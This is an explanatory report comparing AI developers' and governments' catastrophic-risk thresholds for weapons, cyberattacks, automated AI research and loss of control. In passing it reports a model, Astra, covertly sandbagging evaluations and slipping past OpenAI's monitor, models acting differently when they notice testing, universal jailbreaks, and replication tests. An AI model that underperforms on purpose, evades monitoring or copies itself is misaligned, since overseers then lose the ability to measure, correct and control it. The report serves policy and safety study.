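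OpenAI's case is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and depend much less on fissile material and secret bomb designs. OpenAI calls the two risks related but distinct, and says it will prioritise nuclear research because nuclear harm would probably be far more severe. That explains why it would study nuclear risk first better than it explains why it has no radiological threshold. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have thresholds that cover both kinds of weapon, so writing one is possible, though testing against it may be difficult.

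Anthropic also dropped these weapons, but it didn't explain why. In March 2025 it added a second threshold for CBRN weapons, covering models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The removal probably came in the February 2026 rewrite, the only complete revision since then.

Anthropic's May 2025 changelog may offer a clue. Anthropic wrote that its CBRN threat involved large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, most likely through a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. This fits biology much better than nuclear weapons, which few people could build even with excellent advice. In May 2026 Anthropic also revised its novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It now describes the kind of well-funded team a realistic attacker could assemble, not a state programme.

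Anthropic's threshold for automated research also covers weapons development, though Anthropic does not yet test for it, so nuclear weapons could still return to the company's list.

### Twice as fast or five times as fast

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two ways to decide that AI has taken over or transformed AI research. One is whether a model can replace the researchers. OpenAI's Critical level refers to a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Anthropic's threshold refers to models that could substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). These criteria are fairly similar, although Anthropic doesn't require the model to be better than people and OpenAI doesn't mention cost.

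The companies differ much more on the other route, measuring the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to bring about a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. Its example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the step originally took about 20 weeks. Anthropic requires progress at double the normal rate.

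Suppose a company normally takes 20 weeks to produce a new generation of models, and AI cuts this to 10. The company now makes about 5.2 generations a year instead of 2.6. If each generation is as big an improvement as before, this is the doubling that Anthropic describes. To reach OpenAI's Critical level, the company would have to produce a generation every four weeks, or 13 a year.

Halving the time would not be enough alone for Anthropic either. The company's rate of progress must be double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations. Automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The table applies the two tests to some variations on the example.

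| What happens to the 20-week generation | Anthropic's doubling test | OpenAI's one-fifth test |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts it to 10 weeks, and further acceleration looks likely | Met | Not met |
| It falls to 10 weeks because the company doubled its staff and computing power | Not met | Not met |
| AI cuts it to 10 weeks, but the company once kept up a 14-week pace without AI | Not met (1.4 times the earlier best) | Not met |
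| It stays at 20 weeks, but would have slowed to 40 without AI | Not met | Not met |
| AI cuts it to 4 weeks for several months, and further acceleration looks likely | Met | Met |

Anthropic settled the fourth case only in July 2026, when it decided that a constant pace should not count, however much AI had contributed. The threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI systems speed up the building of their successors. In April, Anthropic had already clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define. The July change also made the threshold harder to meet as Anthropic was getting close to it.

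The gap between twofold and fivefold is larger than it sounds, because improvements multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years of progress in one would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Five years of progress in one, OpenAI's pace kept up for a full year, would give about 59,000 times.

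OpenAI has an earlier warning level, High, which a model reaches in self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. A company could probably reach that point well before its pace of progress doubled, so Anthropic's single threshold seems to fall between OpenAI's two. Anthropic no longer has a lower threshold, although it says an earlier or more easily measured one might be sensible.

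### Anthropic reaches its own line

Anthropic's situation in November 2026 closely resembles the 20-week example. METR studied the company's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

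If a generation is a fixed amount of progress on that index, a pace 1.9 times as fast would shorten 20 weeks to about 10.5. The interval runs from about 13 weeks to about 7, so even METR's fastest estimate is still much slower than OpenAI's four weeks. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures from 2024 and METR from a period that runs into 2025, but the different baselines are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

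Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. METR gathered these figures from informal polls and interviews, so they may well be inflated. They still help explain why Anthropic refuses to treat researchers' productivity as a measure of progress, since staff reported a twelvefold gain while the models improved about twice as fast.

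The estimate of 1.9 is so close to 2 that the result depends on judgement. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the Risk Report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

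On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors, in an amended prospectus that Zinner quotes, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's test covers expected doublings as well as observed ones. This is an advantage over a test that waits for results, since benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened. Earlier that month, Anthropic had told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

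Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify.

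### How much agreement survives

The companies also disagree about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at any Critical threshold, though OpenAI applied this rule only in part to Astra. Anthropic's plan for automated research does not include a halt. Anthropic instead promises ambitious security projects, thorough logging of its AI development with AI systems searching the logs for threats, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and externally reviewed reports on all of this. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already has, applied to more kinds of use.

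Anthropic does promise to delay development in some circumstances. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of its competitors, meaning that it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and no competitor will soon do the same. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The November announcement may have brought this promise closer to applying, since Anthropic expects future models to meet the threshold. But it has not said how soon, and it would probably be hard to show that no rival was close behind.

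OpenAI sets a higher threshold for automated research than Anthropic does, but attaches a stricter rule to it. OpenAI's approach would be safer if it could count on recognising in time that the threshold had been crossed. But under its pace test, a company producing a new generation of models every four weeks would have built about three more before it could show that the pace had lasted three months. OpenAI's other test, for a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give earlier warning. Anthropic's approach gives more notice, but a company can cross its threshold and continue development, as Anthropic has done.

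OpenAI and Anthropic agree most about biology. Both would require strong protections for a model that could guide someone with basic scientific training to a known biological weapon capable of mass casualties. Both also worry that AI research could outrun human oversight, but they set their thresholds at very different speeds of research. They agree least about cyberattacks by people, for which only OpenAI has a threshold. Both plan for a model that uses its skills against its own developer, but their headings make them look further apart on this than they are, because OpenAI covers much of that danger under cybersecurity and Anthropic covers it under misalignment.

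## Which risks do governments test for and write into law?

Governments disagree less about cyberattacks than OpenAI and Anthropic do. The UK and US institutes both test models for hacking ability, and the European Union and California both have rules that mention hacking. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified programme to test for that ability alone. Governments give biological and chemical weapons similar attention. They differ most over manipulation and loss of control.

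Government institutes test what AI models can do but usually have no power to stop a release. Legislatures decide which dangers companies must assess and report on, but leave companies to choose most of the tests and thresholds.

### What the UK institute tests

The UK AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 AI systems over two years when it published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. It tests models' skills in chemistry and biology, hacking, and working without supervision. It also studies abilities that could help a model escape human control, the strength of companies' safeguards, and some effects on society. In chemistry and biology, it assesses models partly against the companies' own thresholds, so a company's choice of threshold can influence what the government looks for.

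For biology, the institute has a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs in the subject scored 38%. The best models of 2025 did about 60% better, which works out to a score of roughly 61%.

Another experiment came closer to measuring uplift. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. If one in five people succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean just over half succeeded with a model. Writing feasible instructions doesn't show that someone could carry them out. The institute says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with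 a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures, and the heavier users may have done better partly because they were more motivated.

Models' hacking skills also improved quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they completed half. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, which usually takes a person ten years of experience. Models still struggled to carry out a long attack on a simulated network, but these results are now old, and OpenAI has since rated Astra Critical.

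In its 2026 work on hacking, the UK AI Security Institute also studied how long open-weight models take to match the leading closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards. In July 2026 the institute found that the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to prepare after a hacking ability first appears in a closed model and before anyone can download a model that has it.

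The institute kept testing autonomous replication after Anthropic and OpenAI had demoted it. Its RepliBench tests include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. They were better at getting money and computers than at copying themselves onto those computers and staying there. The tasks are simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence in the real world.

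It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs of sandbagging, using an automated monitor that read what the models wrote. It found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. This finding is less reassuring now than in 2025, because OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's covert sandbagging.

The tests of safeguards show that protection can vary widely from one risk to another. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The institute found it much easier to break models' defences against other kinds of misuse. One reason is that several companies have built extra filters, some of them aimed at biology. But the institute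 also notes that few harmless requests resemble some kinds of misuse, which makes those kinds easier to block without annoying legitimate users. So whether companies list a risk probably explains only part of the difference.

The institute studies only the societal effects that it thinks are closely tied to growing capabilities, and leaves out broader economic and environmental ones. It has run large experiments on persuasion and also studies emotional dependence. In its survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the UK population, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. During an outage of Character.AI, an AI companion service, posts on a Reddit forum for its users rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many people described symptoms of withdrawal. None of the eight developers in the earlier table lists emotional dependence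 as a severe risk.

### How the mandates changed in 2025

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

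Judging by its later test results, the institute changed less than its new name suggests. Ten months after the renaming, it was still publishing on loss of control, persuasion and emotional dependence, which are not security threats in the usual sense. It does seem to have stopped studying bias.

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. In announcing the change, the department said others had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. A few days earlier, commerce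 secretary Howard Lutnick had promised that the government would give companies a place to have a model checked but was "not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Supporters of AI safety rules were relieved that the centre had survived. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. That is a fair description of the testing, because CAISI kept making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models before release. But its mandate has changed. The centre is to assess rival countries' AI systems for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", track international competition, and guard against what the government considers burdensome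 foreign regulation. Its tasks do not include labelling and detecting AI-generated content, on which NIST had published guidance in 2024.

NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current tasks. When it tests for threats to national security, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre's name, its third, follows an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

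The word "demonstrable" matters more than the new name. Testers can show that a model writes a working exploit or gives a novice good laboratory advice, but they find it much harder to show in advance that people might lose control of a model. This difficulty was a stronger reason to leave loss of control off the list in 2025 than it has been since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

### What the US government tests

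By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. Classified testing could help assess nuclear weapons risks, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study elsewhere. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies take part in the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce.

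CAISI has published little about American companies' models, and its most detailed public results concern Chinese ones. In July 2026 it rated GLM-5.2 about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then seven months old, in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 in hacking. UK AISI also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. The two bodies' findings are not fully independent, because they work closely together and published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, the same month.

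CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and found that the model would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. These findings describe a risk to the public, but they also help the centre with its other task, measuring the state of competition with China.

Companies give chemistry less attention than biology, but the centre has partnered with Scale AI on a 600-question chemistry test called DualChem. Scale, which produces data and tests for AI developers, built the test around work that could be harmless or dangerous depending on who is asking. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, about 30 models averaged around 50% accuracy on the test, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a dangerous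 use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn widely circulated tests.

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and had no permanent head. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Since its renaming it has released DualChem and a set of recommended practices for dealing with incidents during AI training and evaluation, but outsiders now learn little about what its testers find in particular models.

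The White House has created a second testing programme. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, assigned a small group of national security officials to build a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability. The government asks participating companies for up to 30 days' access to any model that meets the classified threshold before they release it to "trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The administration had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

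A detailed public test of hacking ability would help attackers, as well as developers who wanted to train models for it, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking where the line is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from AI developers, check the assessments. That would help catch errors in the cyber test but would not extend the programme to biology or loss of control.

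### Other governments

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a centre of expertise and also enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers.

Institutes in Japan and Singapore put more weight on everyday harms. Japan's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety includes fairness, privacy and misinformation alongside dangerous uses, and Singapore has organised tests of cultural bias in Asian languages. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the UK, the US and others. The network's original name included "Safety Institutes". The UK AI Security Institute reported that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in evaluation, which members can agree on without agreeing on which dangers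 matter most.

China is not a member. Its 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concern content, including political content, and require some public services to pass a security assessment. They reflect a different idea of what makes a model unsafe than most company frameworks do, although Chinese researchers also study catastrophic risks, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's list shows.

### The European and American laws

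The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act describes these risks only in general terms. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

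The chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The Code treats AI systems that create or improve other AI systems as one possible source of loss of control and has no separate heading for AI R&D automation. This approach is closer to Anthropic's original worry about sabotage by automated researchers than to OpenAI's worry about the speed of progress.

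Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They have to consider possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then decide which are systemic. This requirement addresses the weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks, which had almost no process for finding new risks, but it leaves the search to the companies themselves. In its legal document, OpenAI describes a process that draws on its own research, outside experts and government agencies, and that identified only the four risks the Code already required. Perhaps nothing else qualified, but OpenAI doesn't list the candidates it rejected, so readers can't judge whether that's true.

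California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of these ways:

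- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

California's wording on cyberattacks is narrow. It clearly covers a model that runs a whole attack by itself, but it might not cover a model that a criminal gang directs closely through each stage, because the gang would be supervising it. OpenAI and the EU, by contrast, both treat help to human hackers as a central part of the cyber risk. California's list also omits manipulation.

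California requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The state does not set the thresholds, run the tests or approve releases. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The legislature's original bill of 2025 used its own definition of critical harm, starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. Developers will still have less time to report a serious safety incident in New York, 72 hours compared with 15 days in most cases in California. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

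The table compares the risks that the two institutes and the two sets of rules cover.

| Risk | UK institute's tests | US centre's stated focus | EU Code | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not in its 2025 overview | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | When the model acts without meaningful oversight |
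| AI R&D automation | Yes, in simplified form | Not named | Under loss of control | Not named |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Only foreign influence through rivals' systems | Yes | Not named |

The US centre may test for risks marked "not named", because its published list only gives examples and its classified work is not public. The only risks that all four name are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, the last with a condition in California's case. Both sets of rules also name nuclear and radiological weapons, which most companies do not. Legislators can require a company to assess a risk without knowing how to measure it, whereas OpenAI won't track a risk until it can measure the capability behind it.

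### One company, two lists

Some developers now keep one list of risks for their own purposes and another to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) introduced its legal list, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May. It applies to models that meet the California and EU definitions, which depend partly on the computing power used in training. The table compares it with the Preparedness Framework, the list OpenAI keeps for its own purposes.

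| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, in one incident |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers |
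| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Named, without tiers of their own |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Some parts are research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Manipulation | Absent | Named, without tiers |

The legal threshold for severe harm is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be catastrophic under California's law but well below the framework's minimum. The capability thresholds, however, are almost the same. Tier 2 for cyberattacks repeats the substance of High, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. The same is true for biology and chemistry. Tier 1 is new and mostly describes models that add little to what is already available to the public.

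OpenAI could defend this by saying that the same skills can cause harms of very different sizes. A model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets might cause $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, depending on who uses it and what they attack. That is plausible for hacking, but the much lower legal definition of catastrophe has not so far led OpenAI to describe an earlier level of danger that calls for strong safeguards.

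The legal list adds the most on loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 when it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can also reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI's sandbagging experiment with Astra is directly relevant to the second condition, but it doesn't prove that the model can evade several kinds of detection. The result can be placed on the legal list's scale, whereas the Preparedness Framework treats sandbagging only as a research category. OpenAI warns that the loss-of-control tiers may change substantially, except for the parts on self-improvement.

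OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework at any time, but it has promised to publish any material change to the legal document within 30 days, with reasons, and to reassess that document at least once a year. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its published framework.

That penalty makes the promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but lets the company decide what is acceptable. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts. The Preparedness Framework, which no regulator enforces, has a stricter rule on halting development at Critical, and the Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent.

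Anthropic also keeps separate lists of risks for its main policy and for California's law. Its compliance framework for the law, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Anthropic was free to leave cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main policy, but it can't drop them from its legal duties as long as California's definition stands.

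## How did the lists come to look alike?

Most of the list is older than the laws that now specify parts of it. Researchers, companies and governments put it together in 2023, starting from a longer list of dangers. By mid-2025 the largest American developers were calling the shortened list an emerging consensus.

### Nine capabilities

In May 2023, before any company had published a framework, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers test their models for abilities that could cause extreme harm. They named nine:

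- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy, meaning the planning needed to gain and use political influence
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is in a test
- self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of its environment and earning money to pay for computers

The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" counted harm as extreme if it killed tens of thousands of people, did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely disrupted the social and political order, for example through a war between states or a significant decline in the quality of public debate. It left out structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with the rest of society, because testing a model reveals less about them.

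The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, became METR that December. Staff of the three companies had therefore co-authored one list before any of the companies had its own.

### What entered and what fell out in 2023

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including having independent experts test major new models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five topics for these tests. Compared with the earlier list, it adds bias and discrimination and a model's use of tools, and omits persuasion, political strategy and AI development.

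Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September. It covered two sources of catastrophe: people misusing a model for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, and models that replicate and act on their own. It mentioned automated AI research only in a tentative sketch of a later, more dangerous level. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Shevlane and colleagues had used the same dollar figure but had also counted disruption of the political order by itself. Anthropic said that harm from broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part was important but outside the policy's scope, which left little room for persuasion or political strategy.

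A week later ARC Evals (now METR) published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general outline for such policies. The outline's two worked examples were biological weapons and autonomous replication.

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report on models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts get CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Until the government had written testing standards, developers had to report any tests they had run on four topics, which closely follow the July list.

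| Commitments, July 2023 | Reporting rule, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Lowering barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors |
| Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| Interacting with other systems and using tools | Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
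| Self-replication | Self-replication or propagation |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Not on this list |

Both texts list the topics in the same order and share some wording, so officials very likely worked from the July text. The July version suggests that the third topic in the October rule refers to models that act through tools, though it could be mistaken for persuasion. Biden did address discrimination and disinformation elsewhere in the executive order.

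Two days later governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also worried that people could lose control of advanced AI and that it could amplify risks such as disinformation.

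OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the last of the year's lists, came out on 18 December. It had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI wanted a compact list, partly for efficiency, and described it as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It put deception under persuasion, and replication and AI R&D under autonomy. The list therefore kept most of the nine capabilities of May 2023 in some form, but it had no heading for political strategy or situational awareness. OpenAI also promised to keep looking for dangers missing from its list.

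### From three frameworks to a consensus

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks, and four more joined later, according to the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison of company frameworks. The first edition, in August 2024, covered only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition added nine more companies.

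Meanwhile, the earlier lists were changing. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with one for AI R&D and removed cyberattacks from its thresholds for further assessment. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, split model autonomy into separate categories, and narrowed its weapons category to biology and chemistry.

That June, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, said that "consensus is emerging" on what frameworks should cover. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists three areas of agreement: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. This was a loose consensus, because the Forum claimed only that every member covered at least two of the three. The third area also combined models that act against human intentions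 with models that automate AI research, so a company that worried about only one of these would still count as covering it.

The table shows which dangers each text singled out.

| Source | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Replication or escape from control | AI R&D automation | Persuasion or disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Any weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
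| White House commitments, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Tentative | No |
| White House order, October 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK government, Bletchley, November 2023 | Biotechnology | Yes | Control in general | No | Disinformation |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | CBRN | Under assessment | Checkpoint | Yes | No |
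| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological, chemical | Yes | Under study | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Weapons appear in every row, and cyberattacks in every row except one, where Anthropic was still assessing them. AI R&D automation first appeared on the researchers' list and was missing from all three government texts of 2023, but the companies later included it again.

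The lists might have converged because of legal definitions, security agencies' priorities, the ease of measuring some risks, borrowing between lists, or independent study of the same evidence. These explanations predict different things about who published first, whose wording recurs, and what happened when circumstances changed.

### Legal definitions

The companies do not seem to have taken their lists from the law. Anthropic published its policy six weeks before Biden signed his order. OpenAI published its own seven weeks after the order, but its list included persuasion, which was not in the order's definition.

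Companies evidently did not need the order to keep chemical, biological and cyber risks on their lists. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. A month later xAI published a draft framework that still covered CBRN and cyber weapons, and in April OpenAI kept cyber, biological and chemical threats on its list.

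The order may still have had some influence while it was in force, and OpenAI says it considers legal and policy mandates when it assesses risks. The EU's Code of Practice and California's law came even later. They can help explain why a company keeps a risk on one of its lists, but not why it chose that risk in 2023.

### The priorities of security agencies

Security agencies already had staff working on weapons and hacking. If their priorities had shaped the lists, companies would have adopted the agencies' categories and neglected dangers that no agency was responsible for.

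Shevlane and colleagues' weapons category covered any weapon that a model could build or gain access to. By the autumn, Anthropic and the White House were both using CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), a standard government grouping. In his order, Biden told the Energy Department to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others. He told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI could help people make CBRN weapons, and had the Defense Department commission a study of biosecurity. He also set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 computing operations, a thousandth of the 10^26 set for other models. Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, read the order's definition as a set of three potential national security risks (CNAS 2023).

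Companies also borrowed methods from safety and security work. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers adapted their threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. The Forum also argued that governments everywhere generally recognise the risks covered by developers' safety frameworks, while views of other AI risks may vary by culture.

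The nine frameworks that METR added between August 2024 and March 2025 fit this explanation better than simple copying. By March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all listed AI R&D automation, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for cyberattacks. If the newcomers had just copied these three companies, AI R&D should have been at least as common among them as cyberattacks. But in METR's table, seven of the nine newcomers listed both cyberattacks and biological weapons, the two areas that governments had singled out at Bletchley, and only three (Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) listed AI R&D. Among the newcomers, only NVIDIA listed persuasion, although OpenAI's framework had been public for more than a year and still included it.

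This is fairly good evidence that governments' concerns mattered, but the pattern may have another cause. Some of the newcomers were not training the most capable models, so they had less reason to worry that their models would automate AI research.

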